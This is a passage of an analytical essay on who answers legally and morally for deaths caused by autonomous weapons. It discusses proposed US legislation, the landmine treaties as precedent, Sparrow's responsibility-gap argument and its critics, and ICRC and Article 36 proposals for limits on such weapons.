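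Several members of Congress have tried to define the authoriser's role by statute. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the most detailed text, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June, the day before the memorandum. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop it, and ensure that its use complies with the law. The bill treats knowledge and control as part of responsibility, whereas under the simplest version of the activation argument, a valid order is enough.

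However, the bill requires that humans be able to supervise or intervene only "when appropriate given system design", and its more detailed design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A weapon built to work without a radio link might therefore comply even if nobody could stop it after launch. But the Pentagon's testing chief would have to certify any unsupervised weapon before it was fielded, and the military would have to keep records of target selection, the system's decision logic and operators' actions. These records could help an investigator find out what the commander had reason to expect.

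The Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" into its draft of the annual defence bill that same month, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgment, but NOTUS noted that it does not specify what that judgment would involve.

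Other bills focus on identifying the responsible person in advance. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, whose scope includes lethal targeting support and autonomous weapons, would require designated decision-makers with documented authority and a practical ability to override the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). A bill that Senator Adam Schiff supports would make the Pentagon designate an accountable commander for any engagement involving AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. That commander would have to keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", a condition that is hard to meet with a weapon that selects its own targets.

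In the House, three members from both parties proposed that every intentionally lethal use of such weapons be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone would seem to be enough. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), for the first five years commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This would give them better information about each target. But it is hard to see how a commander could check the tractor this way if the weapon first detected it on day twenty and fired within seconds.

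The House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would address a problem that is often missing from the activation argument. If software has already drawn up the plan and recommended the road, a commander who activates the weapons may be doing little more than accepting a recommendation.

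### An order without knowledge

Someone who gives an order can be formally answerable for the result without knowing enough to be fairly blamed for it. Suppose the commander read a summary saying that the road weapons had passed their tests, and had no reason to doubt it, but the testers had never tried them on a tractor pulling a high-sided trailer. The commander clearly gave the order, but did not know that the weapons would mistake this tractor for a troop carrier, and may have had no practical way to find out.

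Part of Schmitt and Thurnher's own case for autonomy makes this problem worse. They expect militaries to take humans out of the loop because enemies can jam radio links, remotely operated aircraft need large crews, and combat may become too fast for operators to keep up. They also cite a prediction that advanced weapons could create an environment "too complex for humans to direct". If that prediction is right, the person who activates the weapon will often find it hard to predict what it will do. Activation would still be a decision, but a less informed one than the comparison with a torpedo suggests.

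Some evidence suggests that information gets lost well before it reaches a commander. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a Pentagon AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But if the people building a system do not know whether anyone will monitor it, a commander in the field may not know either.

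Supporters of the view have a good reply to part of this, which is that ignorance does not excuse a commander who could have asked. Anyone about to leave armed weapons on a public road for a month should find out what the testers covered, who lives nearby and what they drive. If the answers are missing, the careful choice is to use a different weapon or a smaller area. On this account the commander is at fault for activating a weapon without understanding it well enough, even if nobody could have predicted the particular tractor. Whether such a fault could be a crime depends on the mental element of the offence, which many careless acts do not meet.

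They can also point out that commanders depend on other people's information in every kind of attack. NOTUS reports that early in the war in Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A person who decides to strike a specific building may still not know what is inside it. If bad data does not remove the commander's responsibility in such a case, it is not obvious why bad sensor data should remove it when the weapon is autonomous. The commander may instead share responsibility with whoever supplied the data or approved the tests.

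I think this reply refutes the claim that delayed weapons leave no one answerable, but it does not show that the authoriser is always the right person to blame. The duty to ask questions only helps when someone has the answer. An enemy might also trick the weapons into firing on civilians, a danger that Gallego raised in his letter. The directive requires testing against adaptive adversaries, so a commander who ignored a known weakness would be at fault. If the trick was new, the commander would still have to explain why the weapons were there, but the enemy would bear most of the blame for the deaths.

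### Writing the decision down in advance

Another reply is to improve the decision itself. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Susannah Kate Devitt proposed that commanders set out in advance what an autonomous system may do on their behalf. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they later became unable to decide. The proposal is meant for operations that move too fast for human deliberation, and for those so slow that nobody could stay alert and well informed throughout. Thirty days beside a quiet road seems to be an example of the slow kind.

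For the road, such a directive might list which types of vehicle the weapons could strike and when they could fire. It might also record what the commander knew about local farms, how much risk to civilians the commander considered acceptable and why, and which events, such as the start of the harvest, would require someone to switch the weapons off. Writing this down would make the commander consider some of the questions that a brief order lets everyone skip. It would also fill the gap left by minefield records, which need not show who ordered the mines or what that person expected.

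The medical comparison is limited because patients who write advance directives mostly risk their own lives, while a commander's directive endangers other people, including the farmer, who never agreed to it. A doctor can also interpret a patient's wishes when something unforeseen happens, but a weapon can apply only the conditions that its designers managed to express through sensors and software. "Stop when the harvest begins" may not be one of them. A person would then have to watch for the harvest, although the directive was partly meant to avoid the need for monitoring.

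Commanders may also be replaced during a deployment. If the commander who signed the directive left on day ten, the order in force on day twenty would still be based on what that commander had known. The successor could say that the decision was already made, and the first commander could say that the situation had since changed. An army could deal with this by requiring each incoming commander to review the directive and either sign it or switch the weapons off.

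## The view that no one can answer, so the weapon must be banned

Some campaigners and philosophers think states should prohibit autonomous weapons because no person chooses whom such a weapon kills, so no one can properly answer for the death. They think better orders and records cannot solve this problem. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, bases much of its legal case on the Mine Ban Treaty.

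### From victim activation to a ban

In a short speech to CCW delegates, *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits victim-activated anti-personnel mines but not command-detonated ones. An operator controls when a command-detonated mine goes off and whom it kills, while nobody controls this with a victim-activated mine. Docherty argued that an autonomous weapon also selects and strikes without human control, so it belongs with the prohibited mines.

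Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) calls control an "underlying principle" of the treaty. It quotes one member state's explanation that a soldier with a command-detonated mine "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation". It also draws on the bans on biological and chemical weapons, because an attacker can choose where to release a gas but cannot control where the wind takes it. On the farmer's road, a soldier holding a switch could have seen the tractor and waited, but the weapons were triggered by sensors, so no one was in a position to do that.

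Docherty's other precedent is weaker. She told delegates that the 1907 Hague convention banned all sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Article 1 applies the one-hour rule only to unanchored mines. Navies could leave anchored mines live indefinitely, provided the mines became harmless if they broke loose. So in 1907 states allowed a weapon that no one controlled, as long as it stayed where a navy had put it.

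The inference from mines also concerns control, and a lack of control does not by itself mean that no one is responsible. An army cannot choose who steps on its mines, yet Amended Protocol II makes it responsible for them. Campaigners therefore need a further argument to show that no one can answer for an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch offers one from criminal law, and philosophers have offered a moral one.

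### What worried the drafters of 1997

The evidence suggests that states banned mines mostly for reasons other than the lack of anyone to answer for the victims, so the ban is not a very close precedent for this view. In the treaty's preamble, they say they want to end the "suffering and casualties" that mines cause. They mention children, refugees who cannot go home, and harm that continues for years after soldiers have laid the mines. They also invoke the rule of distinction, but they do not discuss an operator's control or the difficulty of finding someone to blame.

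The speeches at the 1995–96 CCW conference, where many states first argued for a ban, have the same emphasis. Delegates talked about the number of mines in the ground, the cost of removing them and the civilians they killed. When they talked about responsibility, they usually meant the duty to clear mines or pay for clearance. Those who wanted makers and suppliers to share responsibility thought that it could be assigned. The speeches came more than a year before the Oslo negotiations, so they are better evidence of what supporters of a ban cared about than of why they chose each clause.

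In *Anti-personnel mines*, the ICRC lawyers Droege and Brehm (2025) describe the treaty as a direct response to a long, well-documented history of suffering. They argue that states turned to a ban because the general rules on the conduct of war had not been enough to prevent that suffering. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020) give a similar account of the campaign that preceded the treaty. Campaigners collected data from field hospitals, showed photographs of people who had lost limbs, and pointed to farmland that nobody could use. They also listed loss of control among the features they said mines shared with weapons of mass destruction, but it was a small part of their case.

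The treaty's scope is probably better evidence than anyone's statements about it. If persistence after war had been the only concern, states could have exempted mines that switch themselves off after a few weeks. They had debated such mines at length before 1996, and Droege and Brehm say there is no doubt that the drafters meant the ban to include them. While live, these mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and some fail to destroy themselves on schedule. Their inclusion in the ban gives Human Rights Watch's view some support, since even a short period without control was unacceptable to the drafters.

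But a lack of control cannot have been enough for a ban either, because the treaty permits anti-vehicle mines, which the farmer's tractor could set off without any soldier choosing that moment. The inference depends entirely on the fact that the ban excludes command-detonated charges, and that fact fits either explanation. A charge that needs an operator leaves a decision with a person, and it is also much less likely to kill a child who steps on it ten years later.

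The drafters most likely cared about human control because civilians died without it. Human Rights Watch comes close to saying this when it argues that mines endanger civilians because humans cannot control when they explode. If this was the reason, the precedent strongly supports banning autonomous weapons that often hit civilians, but gives much weaker support for banning any that reliably spare them.

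### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from the premise that fighting justly requires someone who can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths. Part of the reason is respect. Killing people when no one will answer for it treats them like vermin, he argues, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Courts also cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to a weapon that typically makes it impossible to find anyone responsible. This reason for prohibition does not depend on how many civilians the weapon kills.

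His example is an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned and acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

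The commander seems a better candidate, since armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its choice but don't determine it. The more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to punish the commander for what it does.

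The last candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow thinks punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that would leave us feeling we had done wrong if the offender turned out to be innocent. He does not believe machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. An army that uses autonomous weapons must therefore either hold nobody responsible for some deaths or punish an officer for something the officer did not control.

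Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. They make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do. He expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow also suggests that part of what is wrong with mines is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. However, mines do not fit his main argument well. A pressure plate makes no choices, and he says that when a thing has little or no autonomy, whoever put it in place is responsible for the outcome. It is reasonable to object morally that nobody chose the mine's particular victim, but someone is still responsible for the death. Someone who sets a trap on a public footpath has not picked a victim either, and is plainly to blame for the injury.

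Sparrow also concedes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were morally similar to other long-range weapons. This is probably also true of the weapons on the farmer's road if they match sensor readings to a fixed target profile. Under his argument, the family could then blame the commander. His case for a ban would be stronger if the software had spent twenty days revising its own profile of a troop carrier.

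### Replies from philosophers

Michael Robillard thinks Sparrow's machine is an incoherent idea, because it makes real decisions but cannot be responsible for them. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017), the weapon may simply embody decisions that many people made together, in which case its killings raise the same problem as other harms people cause collectively. Or it may be a genuine agent, in which case it can bear responsibility but also has rights or interests of its own. Robillard favours the first description, and writes in a shorter piece, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), that there are "no killer robots, just us". That piece cites the philosopher Susanne Burri for similar views.

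Child soldiers are a problem for this reply. They make real decisions without being fully responsible for them, so the combination is coherent. But they are also a problem for Sparrow. An adult who sends a ten-year-old into battle is to blame for doing so, and international law treats it as a war crime. Similarly, a commander is responsible for deploying a weapon even if nobody can answer for the weapon's choices. Sparrow could agree and say that this is why no one should deploy such a weapon. The commander would then be guilty of using it, though perhaps not of the particular killing.

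Other critics try to hold people responsible without disputing Sparrow's description of the machine. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that it is a mistake to look for one culprit because armies already distribute responsibility through the chain of command. His account fits the farmer's case, where a designer, a reviewer and a commander all contributed. It is less helpful if each of them did a competent job, because small contributions add up to serious blame only if some of the contributors were at fault.

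Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer accept responsibility in advance, agreeing to answer for whatever the machines did in exchange for a prestigious post. Because the officer volunteered, this addresses Sparrow's worry about fairness to the officer. It also gives the farmer's family someone to hold responsible. But an officer who did nothing wrong apart from taking the job does not seem to deserve punishment, and the family might feel that the army had hired someone to take the blame.

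One can also favour a ban without fully agreeing with Sparrow. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, analyses the problem in terms of collective moral responsibility. Miller would prohibit weapons that operate with no human taking part in or supervising the process, but thinks some weapons with a human supervisor may be acceptable under strict conditions.

Mines became an explicit test case when Sparrow returned to the subject in the journal Ethics & International Affairs (2016). He acknowledged that his argument about responsibility was controversial and relied on a demanding idea of autonomy. He thought that some of the weapons in early development probably had no agency and merely carried out their users' intentions. He now asked whether killing someone with such a weapon was compatible with respect for that person.

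A mine kills whoever triggers it, so when an officer orders it laid, it may not yet be determined who the victim will be. If the officer can still show that unknown person the respect owed in war, it is hard to see why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon could not. But Sparrow noted that many people already feel uneasy about mines, and that the comparison might only increase their unease.

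He still supported a ban, arguing that many people are revolted by the idea of sending a machine to kill, and that shared attitudes partly determine what counts as disrespect, as they do with the treatment of corpses. This version of the argument avoids the problems raised by child soldiers and learning machines. However, it depends on attitudes that could change as people get used to the weapons. It also no longer relies on the claim that no one can answer for the deaths, since a commander can be fully responsible for treating an enemy with disrespect.

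### Other lessons from the mine treaties

In a *Yale Law Journal* comment, *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, John Lewis (2015) compares the same two treaties and concludes that Amended Protocol II, with its rules about where and how to use a weapon, is the better precedent. He agrees that mines and autonomous weapons are alike in important ways. Both can kill without further human input, both operate within limits that someone sets in advance, and the danger of both depends on technical details such as the quality of the sensor. But an army will probably be able to track an autonomous weapon and switch it off remotely, so it need not remain a danger for decades. It may also learn to distinguish civilians from combatants, which a mine cannot do.

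Under the regulations Lewis proposes, a weapon with poor sensors might be lawful on a remote battlefield but not in a town. If the enemy did not wear uniforms, the weapon would have to be more discriminating. Close supervision by someone able to cancel an attack would count in its favour. Lewis thinks responsibility should focus on the commander's decision to deploy the weapon, and that an officer who knowingly sends one with weak targeting software into a city should be punished. He cites the protocol's demand for penal sanctions in support. But that provision concerns people who wilfully kill or injure civilians, so he is reading a good deal into it, and he says little about commanders who are merely careless.

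Lewis also sets the moral objection aside without refuting it. He assumes that the law of war exists to reduce suffering, in which case it would be odd to reject a weapon that killed fewer people. Sparrow's premise is that someone owes the dead an answer for their deaths, however few die. A reader who accepts that premise has no reason to drop the objection because sensors improve.

The practical part of Lewis's comment is harder for campaigners to dismiss. He argues that the major powers that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty mostly complied with the milder protocol, though he admits there were breaches. He expects them to stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons too, since these weapons may have much greater military value than landmines.

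Rosert and Sauer want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but they think the mine campaign is a poor model. A mine is a recognisable object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that soldiers may be able to turn on or off. Two drones might look identical even though only one selects its own targets. Mines also caused a characteristic injury and left thousands of victims whom campaigners could photograph. Autonomous weapons will not leave a distinctive wound, because they can carry any kind of munition.

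They also criticise the argument that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. That argument worked against mines because a pressure plate will never get better at telling them apart, but software might. They advise campaigners to argue instead that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, and to call for a positive duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban. This advice would make the campaign less vulnerable to technical progress, but would also move it further from what worried most of the states that banned mines.

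Rosert and Sauer noted that the campaign had already begun to move this way, and the treaty that Human Rights Watch outlined later in 2020 addresses several of their points. It would start with a general duty to maintain "meaningful human control over the use of force". Because this duty concerns conduct, negotiators would not have to list every machine it covers. The treaty would then ban systems that by their nature lack such control, including some whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable. It would also ban systems that use data such as weight, heat or sound to target people. All other systems that select and engage targets would have to meet rules designed to keep humans in control.

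The ban on targeting people resembles the mine precedent most closely. A pressure mine in effect registers a person as a few kilograms of weight, and Human Rights Watch objects that reducing people to sensor data dehumanises them. As with the Mine Ban Treaty, this rule would protect the farmer on the tractor less than a farmer on foot, because the road weapons target vehicles. Unlike that treaty, the proposal would still require meaningful human control over the road weapons, and thirty days without supervision might well fail to meet that requirement.

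Human Rights Watch answers the objection that powerful states would stay out by arguing that a clear prohibition creates a stigma that influences even governments and armed groups that have not accepted it. It adds that states can ban a weapon early, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995, without stopping civilian uses of the technology such as eye surgery. The laser case is only partly reassuring, because delegates could define a blinding laser by the injury it was designed to cause, and autonomous weapons have no such defining injury.

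### How the ban has held

For many years mines were good evidence for the stigma argument. Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that the treaty had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines and had influenced states outside it. Droege and Brehm credit it with helping to cut casualties drastically and with the destruction of millions of stockpiled mines. Thirty member states that once had minefields have declared themselves free of mines. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

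But casualties have risen again. The campaign's annual survey, Landmine Monitor, counted 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024, as Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reported. Its 2026 edition counted at least 6,929 for 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). About 84 per cent were civilians. Myanmar had 1,891 of the casualties and Syria 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

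These totals are weaker evidence about the ban than they seem, because they include casualties from unexploded bombs and shells, which the treaty does not cover. Myanmar has never joined the treaty, and many of Syria's victims were people returning home after the war to ground that was already contaminated. Droege and Brehm wrote in 2025 that improvised mines, mostly laid by armed groups, had for several years caused more casualties than any other type of mine or leftover explosive. The earlier fall in casualties is also uncertain evidence of the ban's effect, because clearance and the end of particular wars save lives too.

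The withdrawals are more damaging. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left by February 2026, citing regional security. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 member states before these withdrawals took effect. Lebanon has since joined, so there are now 162. The United States, which never joined, has also loosened its policy. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the stricter rules the Biden administration adopted in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

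Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this at their meeting in Geneva, stating that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". In UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a speaker called it a "fantasy suspension" and pointed out that the treaty forbids reservations and bans use "under any circumstances". The 2026 survey nevertheless found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

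Lewis predicted much of this. States with a powerful neighbour decided that they might need the weapon, and the ban could not keep them from withdrawing. But the milder rules have not clearly worked better. Russia has accepted Amended Protocol II and has still used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. In *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Human Rights Watch urged the remaining members to condemn the withdrawals loudly, as a campaign that relies on stigma would have to do.

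The withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that a ban on a useful weapon may not survive a serious threat, but they don't affect Sparrow's claim that it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for a machine's choices. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably come under this pressure sooner than the mine ban did. Anti-personnel mines were an old weapon, and the military study the ICRC commissioned in 1996 found them of limited use. Autonomous weapons are new, and the armies that most want them expect them to decide battles.

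## The view that the authoriser can answer only within fixed limits

Some states and organisations want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, rather than rely on the authoriser's judgement alone. The ICRC has argued for binding rules of this kind since 2021. It thinks the person who activates a weapon can make the judgement the law requires only if the weapon's targets, area, running time and surroundings are limited enough to foresee.

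It is hard to say how many governments agree. Midway through the November 2026 Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Neither figure measures support for any particular limit.

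### From legal judgement to limits

Like the US Law of War Manual, the ICRC holds that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful. With most weapons, the attacker judges a known target, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose what will trigger it and probably will not know when or where it will strike.

The ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack, so it wants the authoriser to assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It counts each time the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, so a weapon that can strike ten times may commit its authoriser to ten attacks at once. The authoriser must also allow for any reasonably foreseeable change, which over thirty days on a country road might include a harvest or a column of refugees. Nobody can do this for an open-ended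 number of situations, so the ICRC concludes that strict limits must keep the number small.

The ICRC's 2025 paper sets aside questions of accountability, such as how to hold users to account for harm. It says that humans remain accountable for their legal judgements, but it does not argue that the limits make this possible. That argument needs a further premise, which Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons policy, supplied in a 2019 note. The note calls it morally unfair to assign legal responsibility to someone who cannot properly understand and control the weapon. If that is right, the limits protect the commander as well as the farmer, because they confine the commander's judgements to what a person can know.

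### What the authoriser approves

Richard Moyes explains in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) why this judgement is difficult. A gunner fires at a particular place and time because someone believes the enemy is there, whereas a sensor-triggered weapon applies force to a kind of thing, wherever and whenever its sensors detect one. Its designers therefore have to describe that kind of thing in terms the sensors can register.

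A pressure mine registers only weight. The designer of an anti-personnel mine has soldiers in mind, but a fuze set at 10 kilograms also responds to children, livestock and vehicles. A fuze set at 150 kilograms responds to fewer things, but it still responds to a tractor. Moyes calls the target profile an approximation of what people intend. An authoriser who activates the weapon approves strikes on everything that matches the profile, including things they would never choose to hit.

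Moyes expects commanders to know what besides its intended targets could make the weapon fire, but not the exact sensor settings. If the weapons on the farmer's road respond to the heat of vehicle engines, the testers need to tell the commander that a tractor could set them off, as well as that they work against armoured vehicles. Moyes would not accept ignorance of this as an excuse for destroying civilian vehicles.

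The mismatch matters more as the area, the time and the number of possible strikes increase. As a rough illustration, suppose one farm vehicle a month, on average, uses the road at random times and always matches the profile. The chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent over thirty days, but only about 1 per cent over eight hours. If the weapons also covered a second, similar road, the thirty-day figure would rise to about 86 per cent. The sensors are equally good in all three cases. For a weapon with a single shot, civilian traffic also reduces the chance of hitting a military target. If only five of every twenty vehicles on the road are troop carriers and the weapon cannot tell the difference, it will probably fire its only shot at a civilian vehicle.

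Designers could add a second profile of things to spare, such as ambulances. Moyes objects that the law presumes that an object is civilian if there is doubt, whereas a list of exceptions protects only what the designers described. He suggests that commanders should not count on such features when they estimate civilian harm. This rule seems too strict for a feature that has worked well in realistic tests, but it would stop an army from using an unproven feature to justify placing the weapon on a busier road.

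### The farmer's road under loose and tight limits

Under loose limits, the commander arms weapons along the whole road for thirty days. Nobody watches the weapons, which respond to any warm engine and can fire until they run out of munitions. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it is itself an indiscriminate attack, so the commander could not plead ignorance of the tractor. The commander would also have no good answer if the farmer's family asked why the weapon hit this vehicle.

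Under tight limits, the weapons are live for one night on a kilometre of road that soldiers have searched and closed. They respond to the signature of one model of tank and stop after two strikes, and an operator with a video link can switch them off. If the farmer dies anyway, an investigator can ask who left the barrier open, whether anyone had checked the signature against tractors, and what the operator saw. Tight limits make such deaths rarer and easier to explain, but the investigator might still find that everyone had been careful and nobody deserved blame.

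Fixed limits also make some faults easier to prove, much as the duty to fence a minefield does. If the order allowed eight hours and the weapons were still live on day twenty, the family would not need an expert on machine vision to show that something had gone wrong.

### What the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty that would:

- prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain
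- prohibit those that target people
- allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature
- limit how long they operate, over what area, and how many times they can strike
- confine them to situations without civilians or civilian objects
- require, as far as feasible, that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time, or else that they destroy or neutralise themselves.

The first prohibition would probably cover weapons that keep learning after activation, because they might strike in circumstances that the user never considered. The ICRC compares using them to firing blind. It has similar doubts about some swarms, whose members can interact in ways that a commander could predict only probabilistically.

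The third rule depends on how stable an object's legal status is. A tank will usually still be a military objective next week, but a hotel is one only while troops are using it, and a bridge may be one only because the enemy is about to cross it. Objects that are military by nature are also easier for sensors to recognise. The ICRC contrasts a submarine's signature, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with the shape of a utility truck, which either soldiers or fleeing civilians might be driving. An armed group that moved its fighters in ordinary pickup trucks would therefore be largely safe from lawful autonomous weapons, so states fighting such groups have a reason to resist this rule.

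The supervision rule has a gap, because an army can say that supervision was not feasible. The ICRC narrows this gap somewhat by arguing that existing law may require an attacker to choose another weapon if that weapon would let a person intervene and spare civilians. On this reading, an army could not choose a weapon too fast to supervise and then use its speed to excuse the lack of supervision.

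The ICRC (2026) followed up in August with a working paper on the critical elements of a binding instrument. In *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law and policy blog, the ICRC returned to the need for a specific ban on weapons that target people.

### People and objects

The ICRC argues for treating people differently from objects as targets, partly on the basis of the mine treaties, which banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. It also cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts munitions from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage "a single target object". The ICRC takes these rules as a starting point for autonomous weapons and proposes a ban where the target is a person, and limits on number, time and place where it is an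 object.

The precedent shows that states can agree on such a line and keep to it while developing weapons for use against vehicles. Those weapons can still endanger civilians, as the example of the farmer's tractor illustrates. The ICRC's limits are much stricter than the rules on anti-vehicle mines. If the new treaty covered mines, an ordinary anti-vehicle mine would probably not comply, because weight alone does not distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones and nobody can switch the mine off.

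In a separate legal argument that does not rely on mines, the ICRC notes that a person's status can change in seconds and often depends on intent. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one raising it to shoot. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy can lose that protection for as long as the theft lasts. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. An authoriser cannot settle such questions about an unknown person days ahead. Tighter limits on time and area help only a little, since a soldier can be wounded a minute after activation.

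Like Human Rights Watch, Article 36 objects to reducing people to sensor data. In its note on targeting people, it adds that no one considers the individual when the weapon fires. The profile may also put some groups at greater risk, for example if its designers treat men of fighting age as likely combatants. In another paper, Moyes (2019) supports a ban on any system that uses sensors to identify people as targets.

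The objection is to the profile, so the ban would still permit a strike on a vehicle with people inside. The legal argument supports this distinction well, because a tank remains a military target. The argument from dignity supports it less well, because the crew also die because of a heat pattern, without anyone having considered them individually.

### Graded human control

The ICRC's list applies the same basic limits to every autonomous weapon that remains lawful. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single standard suits both a missile defence system and a weapon that searches for targets among civilians. They want human control to catch the weapon's mistakes, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They distinguish five levels of human control, which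 they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the human does | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves each target that software selects | Against targets identified during planning, or where there are no civilians |
| 4 | Supervises and can abort an attack | For purely defensive systems, such as missile shields |
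| 5 | Activates the weapon and has no further part | Never |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would state the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it works, and the "then" part would set the level of control. Loitering, learning or operating in a swarm would favour the higher levels of control.

The authors doubt that limits on area and time are enough alone. They accept such limits only when they are so tight that a human clearly chooses the target. If an operator identifies a line of tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, the operator has chosen the targets. If the operator only marks out a box and a missile searches it for something to hit, the authors think a link between the person and the strike is missing. Britain's Brimstone missile could work this second way. The Royal Air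 Force asked for a modified version in 2007 because the original, which worked only autonomously, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

Even the tight limits would not meet this standard on the farmer's road. An ambush is not purely defensive, so an operator would have to approve each strike, and the ability to abort one would not be enough. The weapons would then work much like command-detonated charges. The ICRC, by contrast, would accept an unsupervised weapon if supervision was not feasible and the weapon met all the other limits.

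### Objections from both sides

States that oppose new rules can argue that the ICRC's own reasoning makes a treaty unnecessary, because the ICRC derives its limits largely from existing law and says that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of them. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the law requires, and there is good evidence that they do. For example, attacks must be directed at a "specific military objective", but according to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, it is disputed whether a whole class of targets can count as one. If it can, an order to strike "enemy troop carriers on this road" might be specific enough. Otherwise, the commander would need to know much more about the particular vehicle.

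Some of the proposals also go beyond existing law, which permits attacks on objects that are military targets only because of how they are used, and accepts some civilian harm if it is not excessive. States would lose those options by accepting the ICRC's list, so those that want to keep them can reasonably ask for a better reason than clarity. The ICRC then has to rely on its argument that the risk of unlawful strikes is too high.

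Sari (2026) raises a different legal challenge in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that an attacker cannot fully meet the duty to verify a target when activating the weapon, because the duty concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will strike. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding on the target's legal status, and picking out the individual target. On day one, the commander can decide that troop carriers are lawful targets and that the sensors are reliable, but nobody can check the vehicle on the road until it arrives on day twenty.

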